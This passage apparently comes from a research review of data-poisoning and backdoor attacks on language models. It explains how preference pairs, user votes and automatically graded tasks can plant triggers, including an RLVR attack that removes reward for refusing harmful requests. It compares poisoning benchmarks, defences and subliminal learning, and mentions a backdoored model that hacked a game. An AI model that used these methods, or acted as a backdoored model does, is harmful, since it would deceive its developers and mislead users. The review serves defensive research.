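These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks. Rando and Tramèr raised the poison rate until the backdoor appeared, while Wang, Wu and colleagues chose 5% for their main experiment and also obtained longer answers at lower rates. The datasets also differ so much in size that 1% of the Reddit pairs (3,500) is more than 5% of the Anthropic conversations (roughly 2,100). The definition of success varied too, from a change in a harmfulness score to longer answers or a name in one reply out of ten.

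Rando and Tramèr's PPO results are most comparable to those for DPO with random pairs, because both use the same dataset and type of attack. The comparison does not suggest that DPO is easier to poison when the attacker cannot choose the pairs. Poisoning the reward model alone can take far less data. *SAFER* (2025), for instance, cites an attack that flipped only 0.3% of labels. Rando and Tramèr's results show why such a figure cannot replace a test of the final model.

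### Votes from ordinary users

Companies also train models on their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user who can't write the model's responses could plant false information through these votes. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. For the travel assistant, one of the statements could be that the Hotel Quillmere is the best place to stay in Lisbon.

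The choice is random so that the model produces the false statement often enough for it to be upvoted, but not so consistently that the model has little left to learn from the vote.

In their main experiments, the researchers used a method called KTO, which needs no pairs. For one response y with a vote f of +1 or −1, the loss is

1 − σ(fβ(log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − z₀)),

where z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point on that prompt. An upvote raises the probability of the response and a downvote lowers it. The label function L therefore only has to change a sign.

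In the first experiment, the attacker had more power, to test how much a model could learn from preference training. The attacker wrote directly into the data and poisoned 10% of the 2,000 examples. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short general exam barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

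Those two success rates do not apply to votes alone. However, Hillel and colleagues report that votes also planted invented facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits, under both KTO and DPO. They simulated the feedback rather than attacking a live service. One user could hardly supply 10% of the votes on a service that collects millions, although the share might matter less for a subject that nobody else asks about.

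Developers can also have another AI model rank the responses, though Baumgärtner and colleagues excluded such feedback from their study. The risk depends mainly on whether the attacker can influence the ranking model. If that model had a backdoor, it would presumably act like a poisoned reward model and favour the attacker's responses only when the trigger appeared in the text it ranked. A developer who used prompts without the trigger might then get normal rankings despite the backdoor.

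### Tasks with automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dispenses with preferences altogether. The training data are tasks, such as mathematics problems, each with a correct answer or a test. The model attempts each task several times, and a program gives every attempt a reward rᵢ. A common algorithm then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

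and makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one has an Aᵢ of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. A poisoned task therefore has an effect only if the model shows the wanted behaviour in some attempts and not in others, much like the random choice in the voting attack.

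Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, used 200 poisoned tasks to plant a backdoor for harmful requests, without changing the program that checked the model's answers. Each task combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and the program checked only the final answer to the problem. They designed the tasks so that the model received no reward if it refused. Training therefore favoured compliance, even though no one had written a harmful answer for the model to copy.

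Guo and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science or programming tasks. With the trigger present, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 75.7% of the time after training on poisoned mathematics data, compared with 10.7% after training on clean data. They report an average increase of 73%, but their results across all models and subjects show a rise of about 55 percentage points over the original models. Scores on ordinary tasks were about the same as after clean training.

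Training on the 200 poisoned tasks alone worked about as well as mixing them with 8,000 to 13,000 clean ones, which fits the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Guo and colleagues chose the tasks with the help of several other models, so 200 random ones might be less effective.

Most of the four specifications carry over to such data. The poison set consists of tasks, and the trigger function changes their wording. The label function needs a broader definition, because a task does not come with one response to imitate. It comes with a rule R that assigns a reward to any response, so poisoning becomes

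P(x, R) = (T(x), L(R)).

Swapping a preference pair is a simple case of this, in which R covers only two responses. Guo and colleagues changed the prompts but not the answer key, so a reviewer who checked the key would find no errors.

The same could happen to the travel company. Suppose a task lists the prices of five Lisbon hotels and asks for the cheapest, and the attacker has added the Quillmere at the lowest price. "Hotel Quillmere" is then the correct answer to the question as written. A human label disagreement of 0 would be accurate but would not help detect the attack, because the attack depends on what the reward encourages. Only a test of the trained model could show whether the assistant would go on to recommend the hotel without the list.

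The dataset may also not contain the poison behaviour, since the model produces it during training. A developer would then have to inspect the model's outputs during training and the rewards they received, not just the data.

Assessing these attacks in deployment also requires distinguishing attackers who supply tasks from those who control rewards. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes SleeperNets, an attack on reinforcement learning in which the attacker observes completed training episodes and alters their rewards before the model learns from them. This attacker interferes with the training itself, whereas someone who adds tasks to a public collection never sees the model attempt them. An attacker who can edit only the program that checks the model's attempts falls between the two, because that program may come with the dataset or belong to the developer's own software.

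## What the benchmarks measure and find

Most of the studies described so far tested one attack on a few models, and each defined success in its own way. A benchmark tests many attacks or many models with the same procedure, which makes its results easier to compare with one another.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) trains 22 models on poisoned preference pairs. *BACKDOORLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares five attacks on training data with attacks that edit a model's weights, change its hidden states while it runs, or plant false reasoning steps in its prompt. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 attacks, of which seven fine-tune the model and five act only through its input.

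*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often ten poisoned examples make a model insert a chosen word or name into one kind of text. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) presented about 800 backdoored models for testing methods of finding triggers. A sixth benchmark, PADBench, comes from a 2025 paper on detecting backdoors in adapters.

### Six benchmarks in one table

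For BackdoorLLM, the table covers only the attacks on training data, and for ELBA-Bench only those that fine-tune the model.

| Benchmark | Poison set | Trigger | Behaviour | Deployment | Poison rate | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonBench | Preference pairs | Short question after the prompt | Mention a subject, or answer worse in one respect | Data poisoning | 3% or 5% | 22, up to 32 billion parameters | Mentions: 0.7 to 81.9 points above a clean model, on average |
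| BackdoorLLM | Film reviews, instructions, harmful requests | One to three fixed words or phrases | Wrong label, slanted answer, refusal, compliance | Only the data change, but the attacker may run the training | 50% for harmful requests | 6, from 7 to 70 billion | Harmful requests: 84% to 90% on average, in four models |
| ELBA-Bench | Texts to classify, harmful requests, requests for code | Differs by attack | Wrong label, compliance, insecure code | Model poisoning | Not given beside the scores | 12, open and closed | 8% to 100% in classification |
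| PADBench | – | Four types | None in open-ended text | – | Not varied | – | – |
| PoisonForge | Requests for poems or stories | None | Mention a year, bird, country or singer | Data poisoning | 1% | 12, from 2 to 32 billion | Poems: 38.8% on average, 57% to 92% at best |
| ToxScreen | Harmful requests, instructions, questions about a person | Word, phrase, group of names, style or subject | Compliance, wrong safety label, negative tone, criticism of a person | Finished models, made with poisoned data | 1%, 5% or 10%, mostly 10% | 6, from 1 to 70 billion | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests |

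The PADBench row is based on a comparison table by Hughes and colleagues, which is not fully reliable about the other benchmarks. They write that neither BackdoorLLM nor PoisonForge varies the poison rate or evaluates defences, but their table lists PoisonForge as varying the rate. The contradiction may arise because Sun and colleagues used a 1% rate for almost all of PoisonForge and tried 2% with only one model on one task. For BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues tested seven defences and varied the number of poisoned examples, so the text is wrong on both points. Hughes and colleagues also list PoisonBench among benchmarks that focus on classification, although its models generate free text.

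### Making a model mention a subject

The tests closest to the Hotel Quillmere count how often a model mentions something. Fu and colleagues took about 4,800 of 160,800 preference pairs, added "What do you think?" to each prompt, and had GPT-4o-mini work one of four subjects into the preferred response: Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They then trained each model with DPO. If f is the share of answers that mention the subject, their two scores are

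attack success = f(poisoned model, trigger) − f(clean model),

stealth = 1 − |f(poisoned model, no trigger) − f(clean model)|.

Average attack success over the four subjects ranged from 0.67 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.90 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Success also varied widely between subjects within a model. Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often than its clean counterpart but Tesla only 6 points more often. On immigration, Llama-3-8B scored 64.09, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.75.

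Stealth was above 97% for nearly every model, but a high stealth score means little without the attack success score. Yi-1.5-9B scored 99.43% on stealth because it had learned almost nothing from the poison. Fu and colleagues multiply the two scores to get an overall score, which nearly equals attack success when stealth is close to 100%.

Their second attack aimed to lower one quality of the answers, such as helpfulness or honesty. They reversed the ranking in 5% of another preference dataset, choosing pairs whose responses differed in the targeted quality but were about equally good overall. They measured attack success as the fall in a reward model's rating of the answers. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and honesty by less than 12. Yi-1.5-9B had hardly mentioned any of the four subjects in the first attack, but its apparent resistance did not extend to the second, where it lost 27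 points on average over the four qualities, similar to the other models of its size.

### Ten examples and no trigger

Sun and colleagues added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 tasks. All 10 came from one additional task, such as writing a poem from a title, and their answers contained a word or name chosen by the attacker. After training on the data for six passes, the model was meant to insert that word or name whenever it received that task. The attack doesn't alter the request, so in Fendley and colleagues' terms its trigger function is the identity.

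The researchers tested 16 configurations on each model, varying the kind of entity (four kinds), whether it was fixed or could be any member of a category, and whether it was included once or five times per answer. The table gives average success rates for poems of about 500 words.

| Entity in the ten examples | One mention per answer | Five mentions per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same one every time | 26.0% | 57.7% |
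| Any member of the category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

With five mentions, the category version succeeded 77.9% of the time when the category was years, but 12.7% when it was male pop singers. Models generalised from a few years to many others, but with singers they mostly repeated the two or three names in their training data.

Sun and colleagues emphasise that attacks on 11 of the 12 models succeeded more than 70% of the time. Those rates are for each model's most vulnerable configuration, chosen after testing all 16. The average over all configurations was 38.8%. An attacker who could not test them all might still beat the average by using five mentions instead of one, which worked better for every model and kind of entity.

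Average success also varied by type of text: 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for stories based on a short summary, and 12.3% for stories that had to include given facts. With one fixed mention, success fell from 33.7% for texts of 100 words to 11.4% for texts of 1,000 words. Sun and colleagues attribute this drop to dilution, meaning that one word is a smaller part of a longer text.

A further test on Qwen-2-7B complicates that explanation. Success rose from 13.2% to 45.6% when the year had to appear in the first fifth of a 1,000-word answer, and to 32.2% when it had to appear in the last fifth. The year was an equally small part of the text in all three cases, so a predictable position seems to make the behaviour easier to learn. This model also had a lower success rate at 500 words (4.4%) than at 1,000, contrary to the paper's claim that success fell steadily with length in all models.

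The largest difference came from the training method. On three models, attacks had an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA adapters and 4.7% when all the weights were trained. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in a few parameters. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could account for much of the gap. Computing the training loss over the instructions as well as the answers reduced the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%, and the learning rate is not an obvious confounder in that comparison.

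Unwanted mentions on other tasks were rare, averaging 0.47%. The abstract gives the rate as below 0.5%, but three models exceeded this, with Llama-3.1-8B the highest at 1.38%. The researchers did not count mentions in the other two creative-writing tasks, where a model poisoned on poems would be most likely to produce unwanted ones.

### What the choice of trigger changes

Fu and colleagues used only one trigger in their main comparison of 22 models. When they repeated the Tesla attack on two models with other triggers, the results changed greatly.

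| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| "think" | 56.8 | 87.7 |
| "take a nap" | 84.5 | 95.6 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |

With the main trigger, Qwen appears far more vulnerable than Llama, but with "SUDO" the two differ by less than three points. Fu and colleagues note that triggers unrelated to the surrounding text tend to work better. Ordinary users write "please" and "What do you think?", so some clean examples probably contain these words and teach the model to ignore them. A low score in the main comparison may therefore reflect a poor trigger rather than a robust model.

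Another test used triggers that were absent from training. In training, poisoned prompts contained the line "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025", and clean prompts contained the same line with 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness rating was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023, but 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the drop, because 2020 and 2021 were also absent from training.

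In a similar test, clean prompts specified version 0.8 or 0.9, and poisoned prompts specified 1.1 or 1.2. The behaviour carried over to the new versions 1.3 and 1.4. This is weaker evidence that the models learned the order of the versions, because the first digit alone separates the two groups. Fu and colleagues describe both results as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims during training. The results show that a learned condition can extend to new values, but they provide no evidence about a model's aims.

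Liu and colleagues measured the false trigger rate, the share of inputs with a wrong trigger that still produce the target label. An attack with composite triggers on Llama-2-7B had a success rate of 100% on tweets and a false trigger rate of 99%. The success rate alone would not have shown that the wrong trigger worked almost as well as the right one. Another attack, GBTL, had a false trigger rate of 8.75% on the same data. Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time.

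### What more poison changes

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the share of triggered answers that mentioned the subject. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B it was

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where r is the poison rate as a fraction. The logarithm must be natural for the formula to come close to the measured rates. It then gives these values:

| Poison rate | Answers that mention Tesla, from the formula |
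|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

In Fu and colleagues' formula, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. Low rates therefore have almost no effect, and most of the increase comes between 3% and 5%. This contradicts their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially.

The formula is also unreliable for other cases. For Trump and the same model, it predicts mentions in 189% of answers at a poisoning rate of 3%. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14B, it predicts 6.5%, but the measured figure was about 65%. The dataset's size was fixed, so these results don't show whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned examples matters.

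The effect of extra poison depends on how well the attack already works. When Li and colleagues raised the number of poisoned harmful requests from 100 to 400, the success rate of their BadNets attack, which inserts a single invented word, rose only from 82.7% to 87.9%. Sun and colleagues raised one success rate from 4.8% to 28.6% by going from 10 to 20 poisoned examples. A benchmark that uses a single poison rate can therefore test one model at a point where more poison would greatly increase success and another where it would make little difference.

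### High scores from attacks that did little

Li and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 400 harmful requests that contained a trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 400 without the trigger, paired with safe answers. They also tested the original models with and without the trigger. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests in the BadNets attack.

| Model | Original, with trigger | Poisoned, without trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Rise over the original, in points |
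|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.32% | 35.40% | 87.88% | 61.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 15.79% | 9.09% | 90.91% | 75.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.65% | 36.72% | 86.87% | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.21% | 57.92% | 89.80% | 6.6 |

All four models have about the same attack success rate by the usual measure, but Mistral complied with most harmful requests even before it was poisoned. The attack raised its rate by 6.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance with only about 120 test requests.

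The poisoned Mistral model nevertheless complied 31.9 points more often with the trigger than without it, so it had probably learned a backdoor. Most of that gap arose because compliance without the trigger fell from 84.47% in the original model to 57.92%. The safe answers in the training set had presumably taught the model to refuse. Li and colleagues attribute compliance of about 61% without the trigger under two other attacks to Mistral's inherent weakness, but those figures come from poisoned models and understate that weakness.

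The original model is an imperfect baseline because it was not fine-tuned. Comparing the poisoned model with one fine-tuned on only the safe answers would isolate the effect of the poison. Fu and colleagues compared each poisoned model with one trained in the same way on clean data, and Hughes and colleagues also trained clean controls.

Sun and colleagues checked that their models never mentioned the chosen entities on the unrelated tasks before fine-tuning, but they report no such baseline for the poems and stories. A clean model might well mention a bird in a poem, or a year between 1970 and 2025 in a story about a person's life, and the category version counts any such mention as a success. The low averages for single mentions limit how large this baseline could be overall, but it could still be substantial when the category is years.

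In classification, a failed attack can have a success rate of 50%. Liu and colleagues report these results for BadNets on Llama-2-7B:

| Dataset | Number of classes | Success rate | One class's share, if all are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 51.5% | 50% |
| Text messages (SMS) | 2 | 54.0% | 50% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 27.4% | 25% |
| Encyclopaedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 7.9% | 7.1% |

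If the test sets were balanced, a classifier that ignored the trigger and labelled nearly everything correctly would produce almost exactly these figures. The attack therefore probably had no effect on any of the four datasets. The 51.5% figure does not show that the attack half succeeded, and the 7.9% figure does not show that it was much weaker.

### Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be ranked

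BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench have several attacks, models and datasets in common. For Llama-2-7B, their success rates differ widely even when the names match.

| Attack and test | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, film reviews | 100% | 51.5% |
| BadNets, harmful requests | 87.9% | 44.0% |
| VPI, film reviews | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| VPI, harmful requests | 81.8% | 14.8% |
| Composite triggers, film reviews | 98.9% | 55.3% |
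| Composite triggers, harmful requests | 84.9% | 69.0% |

The two benchmarks' results sometimes agree, as on Mistral-7B, where BadNets succeeded with about 90% of harmful requests in both. But on Llama-2-7B the order of the attacks differs between the benchmarks, so adding a correction to one benchmark's scores would not make them comparable with the other's.

Two groups of researchers can use the same name for different attacks. Virtual prompt injection (VPI) originally inserted nothing into the prompt, but Li and colleagues' version puts the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each instruction. All five of their data attacks insert fixed strings and differ only in which strings they insert and where. Their results are therefore weak evidence about triggers based on topic, style or sentence structure.

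The ranking of models can also differ between benchmarks. PoisonBench and PoisonForge both count mentions of an entity, and these are the average scores for four models that appear in both.

| Model | PoisonBench, points above a clean model | PoisonForge, share of poems |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.1 | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 | 35.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.7 | 32.7% |

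Mistral is the most vulnerable of the four models in one benchmark and the least vulnerable in the other. Fu and colleagues used a trigger and thousands of preference pairs, while Sun and colleagues used ten written answers and no trigger. The model versions may also differ. Neither ranking shows which models are easier to poison in general.

An attack's success rate can depend as much on how success is defined as on the attack itself. One of the prompt attacks in BackdoorLLM plants examples of false reasoning so that the model multiplies its answer to a mathematics problem by 2.1. For the same set of Llama-2-7B answers, the success rate was 82.5% if success meant including the false step but only 8.6% if it meant reaching the attacker's intended result, presumably because the model often got the original problem wrong.

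### Defences and the search for triggers

Li and colleagues tested six defences against their five data attacks on Llama-2-7B. In one task the trigger was meant to make the model refuse harmless requests, and in the other to make it comply with harmful ones. The table gives average success rates over the five attacks.

| Defence | Unwanted refusal | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
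| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning, which removes some weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.0% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The paper's defence table gives an average compliance rate of 96.1% for harmful requests without a defence. That column repeats the results of a different task, the misclassification of film reviews, and the correct average is 84.2%. The error makes most defences seem to lower compliance by 10 to 13 points, but only CleanGen had a clear effect against the correct baseline.

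CleanGen's 0.09% is probably the fraction 0.09, or 9%, because a single success among 200 test instructions would be 0.5%. For refusals, the researchers chose a sampling temperature of 3, which makes a model's output close to random. This setting may have suppressed the refusals by spoiling the answers. Their text-quality score could not reveal this, since it is the same with and without the temperature change, which suggests that they did not calculate it from the answers. A seventh defence, in which GPT-4 searched prompts for triggers, also did poorly at detecting the refusal attack.

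Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to the refusals' fixed wording, which gives a defence one consistent response to suppress, whereas harmful answers vary with the request. A defence that works against refusals may therefore fail against more varied outputs, such as warm recommendations of the Hotel Quillmere.

Hughes and colleagues studied a defender who has a finished model and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. They tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which repeatedly replaces tokens in a short string to make a compliant answer more likely. GCG and the variants they tested never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks.

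A simpler look-up worked better. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The test shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but it doesn't show that a defender would have included it.

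A defender could search for a one-token trigger in Llama 3 by testing all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. An exhaustive search for a two-token trigger is impractical because there are more than 16 billion possible pairs, and a sentence-length trigger has even more possible combinations.

A high rank does not always identify a backdoor either. In one safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger came 345th. To separate triggers from accidental jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate changes the link between the input and the weights. If B is the strength of the model's internal signal for refusal, θ the weights and x the input, they calculated

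σ₁ = the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x,

and divided its value with the candidate by its value without. Planted triggers tended to have a low ratio, while most of the accidental jailbreaks did not. For models with other behaviours, they replaced refusal with the matching signal. This looks promising, but the paper gives no error rates for the filter, and its threshold is 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results. A test on new models with a threshold fixed beforehand would be more convincing.

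Some of the backdoors were also weak. In six of the 24 combinations of behaviour and model size, even the strongest backdoor succeeded less than half the time. A search may fail on these models because there is little to find. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 points in some models, and the researchers suggest that such a shift could reveal tampering. But they measured it against a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which the defender in their setup does not have.

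### What an attack paper should report

Benchmarks cannot make up for missing information in the papers that propose attacks. A reader needs at least the following to compare one attack with another:

- The four specifications, including the exact trigger and its position, the rule for selecting test inputs, and whether the attacker chose any training settings.
- The number of poisoned examples, any clean counterexamples the attacker planted, the size of the whole training set, and the number of passes through it. A percentage alone is not enough, particularly if it refers to one class or task.
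- The success rate of the poisoned model and of a clean control, each with and without the trigger. The control should have the same training apart from the poison. If there is no trigger, two rates are enough.
- The result of every configuration, with the average and the range. If the paper highlights the best one, the authors should have chosen it on different test inputs.
- The number of test inputs and independent training runs. When Sun and colleagues repeated some configurations with three samples of data, the standard deviation reached 16 points in one case.
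- Results for near misses of the trigger and for tasks similar to the target, as well as for unrelated tasks.
- The definition of success, some complete answers, and the error rate of any judge model on answers that people have checked.
- The exact version of the model, the training method and the learning rate.

The four success rates are the cheapest of these to provide and would prevent many of the misreadings above. Write p₁ and p₀ for the poisoned model's rates with and without the trigger, and c₁ and c₀ for the control's. Then p₁ − c₁ is what the poison added when the trigger was present, p₀ − c₀ is what it added when the trigger was absent, and

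(p₁ − p₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

is how much more the trigger mattered after poisoning.

For BadNets on Mistral-7B, using the original model in place of the missing control, the three differences are 6.6, −26.6 and 33.1 points. In the earlier test of the travel assistant, the first difference was 73 points. Ranking the two attacks by success rate would put BadNets first, at 89.8% against 75%, even though the poison added more in the travel assistant test.

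## Other classifications, and cases that strain all of them

The reporting list above builds on the four specifications, but other researchers classify the same attacks differently. In 2025 alone, researchers grouped them by training stage, by how the poison is made, by the attacker's goal, and by technique.

### Four ways of sorting the same attacks

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoor attacks by whether the attacker acts during pretraining, during fine-tuning, or at inference, when the model is in use and only its input can change. This helps a developer decide where to put checks. In principle each attack belongs to one stage, but the survey places W2SAttack, which passes a backdoor from a small model to a large one, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. It also counts editing the weights of a finished model as a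 pretraining attack, so a developer can't always tell from the class when an attack happens.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, group attacks by how the attacker makes the poison. Their six families are heuristics, label flipping, feature-space attacks, bilevel optimisation, influence-based methods and generative models. The grouping is useful to researchers who build attacks, and to defenders who want to estimate how much skill and computing power an attacker needs. The families overlap because label flipping is a kind of change and bilevel optimisation is a way of choosing one. For example, Zhao and colleagues cite an attack that uses bilevel optimisation to choose labels.

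They also describe attacks along seven dimensions. One separates attacks that change the label, the input or both, much like the combinations of T and L. They treat any attack that changes only the input as clean-label, which is risky for text because inserting "no" can make an unchanged label wrong.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy that NIST plans to update every year. Its intended readers include people who govern AI systems as well as those who build them. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the goals are to disrupt the service (availability), make it produce what the attacker wants (integrity), extract private information (privacy), or get around restrictions on its use (misuse). These goals are distinct, but one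 technique can serve several of them, so data poisoning appears under both availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* sorts poisoning attacks into five groups: label flipping, trigger-based backdoors, semantic poisoning (planting false or slanted content), training data reduction and style manipulation. Someone reviewing a dataset could use them as a checklist. The groups overlap, however. For example, the paper calls style manipulation a type of backdoor.

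| Classification | What decides the class | The attack on the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | When the attacker acts | Fine-tuning |
| Zhao and colleagues | How the attacker makes the poison | Heuristic, since the attacker wrote a sentence by hand |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Goal, stage, capabilities and knowledge | Integrity violation in training, through control of some training data |
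| Dialect-bias paper | Technique | Trigger-based backdoor, and semantic poisoning because the hotel is false |

The table omits the attacker's knowledge because sources define the terms for it differently. Zhou and colleagues call most backdoor attacks "white-box" because they need access to training data, although their table lists several data poisoning attacks as "gray-box". Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" to mean full knowledge of the system and treat control of data as a separate capability. If the attacker on the travel assistant can alter 200 examples but knows nothing about the company's model, the attack is therefore white-box in the first scheme and close to black-box in the second.

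### No visible trigger and no wrong answer

Sun and colleagues found that training on ten poems that mentioned a bird or a country made models mention one in new poems. The four specifications describe this attack easily, since the training examples are requests for poems, T leaves them unchanged, and the behaviour is mentioning the bird or country. The other schemes fit less well. Sun and colleagues call the attack targeted, but Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted poisoning" for attacks on a few chosen inputs, not on every request of one kind. Semantic poisoning is the closest of the five technique groups, but it fits imperfectly because the poems contain nothing false.

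The trigger in the dialect-bias paper's own experiment is African American Vernacular English, which its speakers would not recognise as a trigger. The researchers paired prompts in the dialect with toxic, stereotyped replies and fine-tuned small Llama models on them. At a poison rate of 1%, the 1-billion-parameter model became markedly more toxic in its replies to prompts in that dialect. Speakers activate the behaviour by writing as they normally do, so the attacker needs to control only the training data. This conflicts with a statement by Vassilev and colleagues, made about classifiers and other predictive systems, that a backdoor attack requires control of both training and test data.

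In both experiments, a careful reader could see what the poisoned examples had in common, which isn't possible with subliminal learning.

### Traits carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before this training.

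Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Later work extended it to capabilities and backdoors. In a backdoor test in *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models trained only on numbers generated by a teacher model tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes.

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on 10,000 number lists per dataset and found the effect fragile. It was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate size, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and depended on the system prompt. Before this training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. Students were then trained, with Qwen's default system prompt present, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only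 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. Switching the adapter off at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles, so a phrase that nobody had chosen as a trigger was acting as one.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes the claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo also found the effect when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model without chat training. They then tested how closely the teacher and student models must be related. The table shows how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and those students' median gain in probability, in percentage points.

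| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared starting point, as earlier work had suggested it did, but the effect is typically small without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between 7-billion-parameter OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. This is compatible with the finding by Tang and colleagues, who searched many training settings for any student that beat all the controls. Such a search can reveal an effect too weak to show up in a single ordinary run.

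Tang and colleagues' work also suggests that how often each number appears carries some of the teacher's preference. They took lists from an unmodified model and replaced each number with a random draw that matched how often the biased teacher used it. In three Pythia models, these lists transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference. In four larger OLMo models, the share was 5% to 36%, so something besides frequency mattered there.

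These conditions are hard for an attacker to meet. The victim would have to train on output from a close relative of its own model, and people would have to use the student model under a similar system prompt. Both conditions are more plausible inside a company that trains new models on the output of its old ones, but there the cause is more likely to be an accident than an attack.

### A poison set without a poisoned example

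Subliminal learning fits the notation only with some stretching. The prompt is an ordinary request to continue a list, so T is the identity. The answer is a list of numbers that satisfies the request, so human label disagreement is 0. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the unmodified teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and p₁(y|x) the same for the teacher that loves cats. The attacker replaces

y drawn from p₀(y|x) with y drawn from p₁(y|x).

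Here L changes the source of the answers instead of editing them, and any single list could have come from either source. The training part of the poison set is everything the biased teacher wrote, and a reader could not pick it out from the lists alone. The test part consists of questions about animals and shares no content with the training part.

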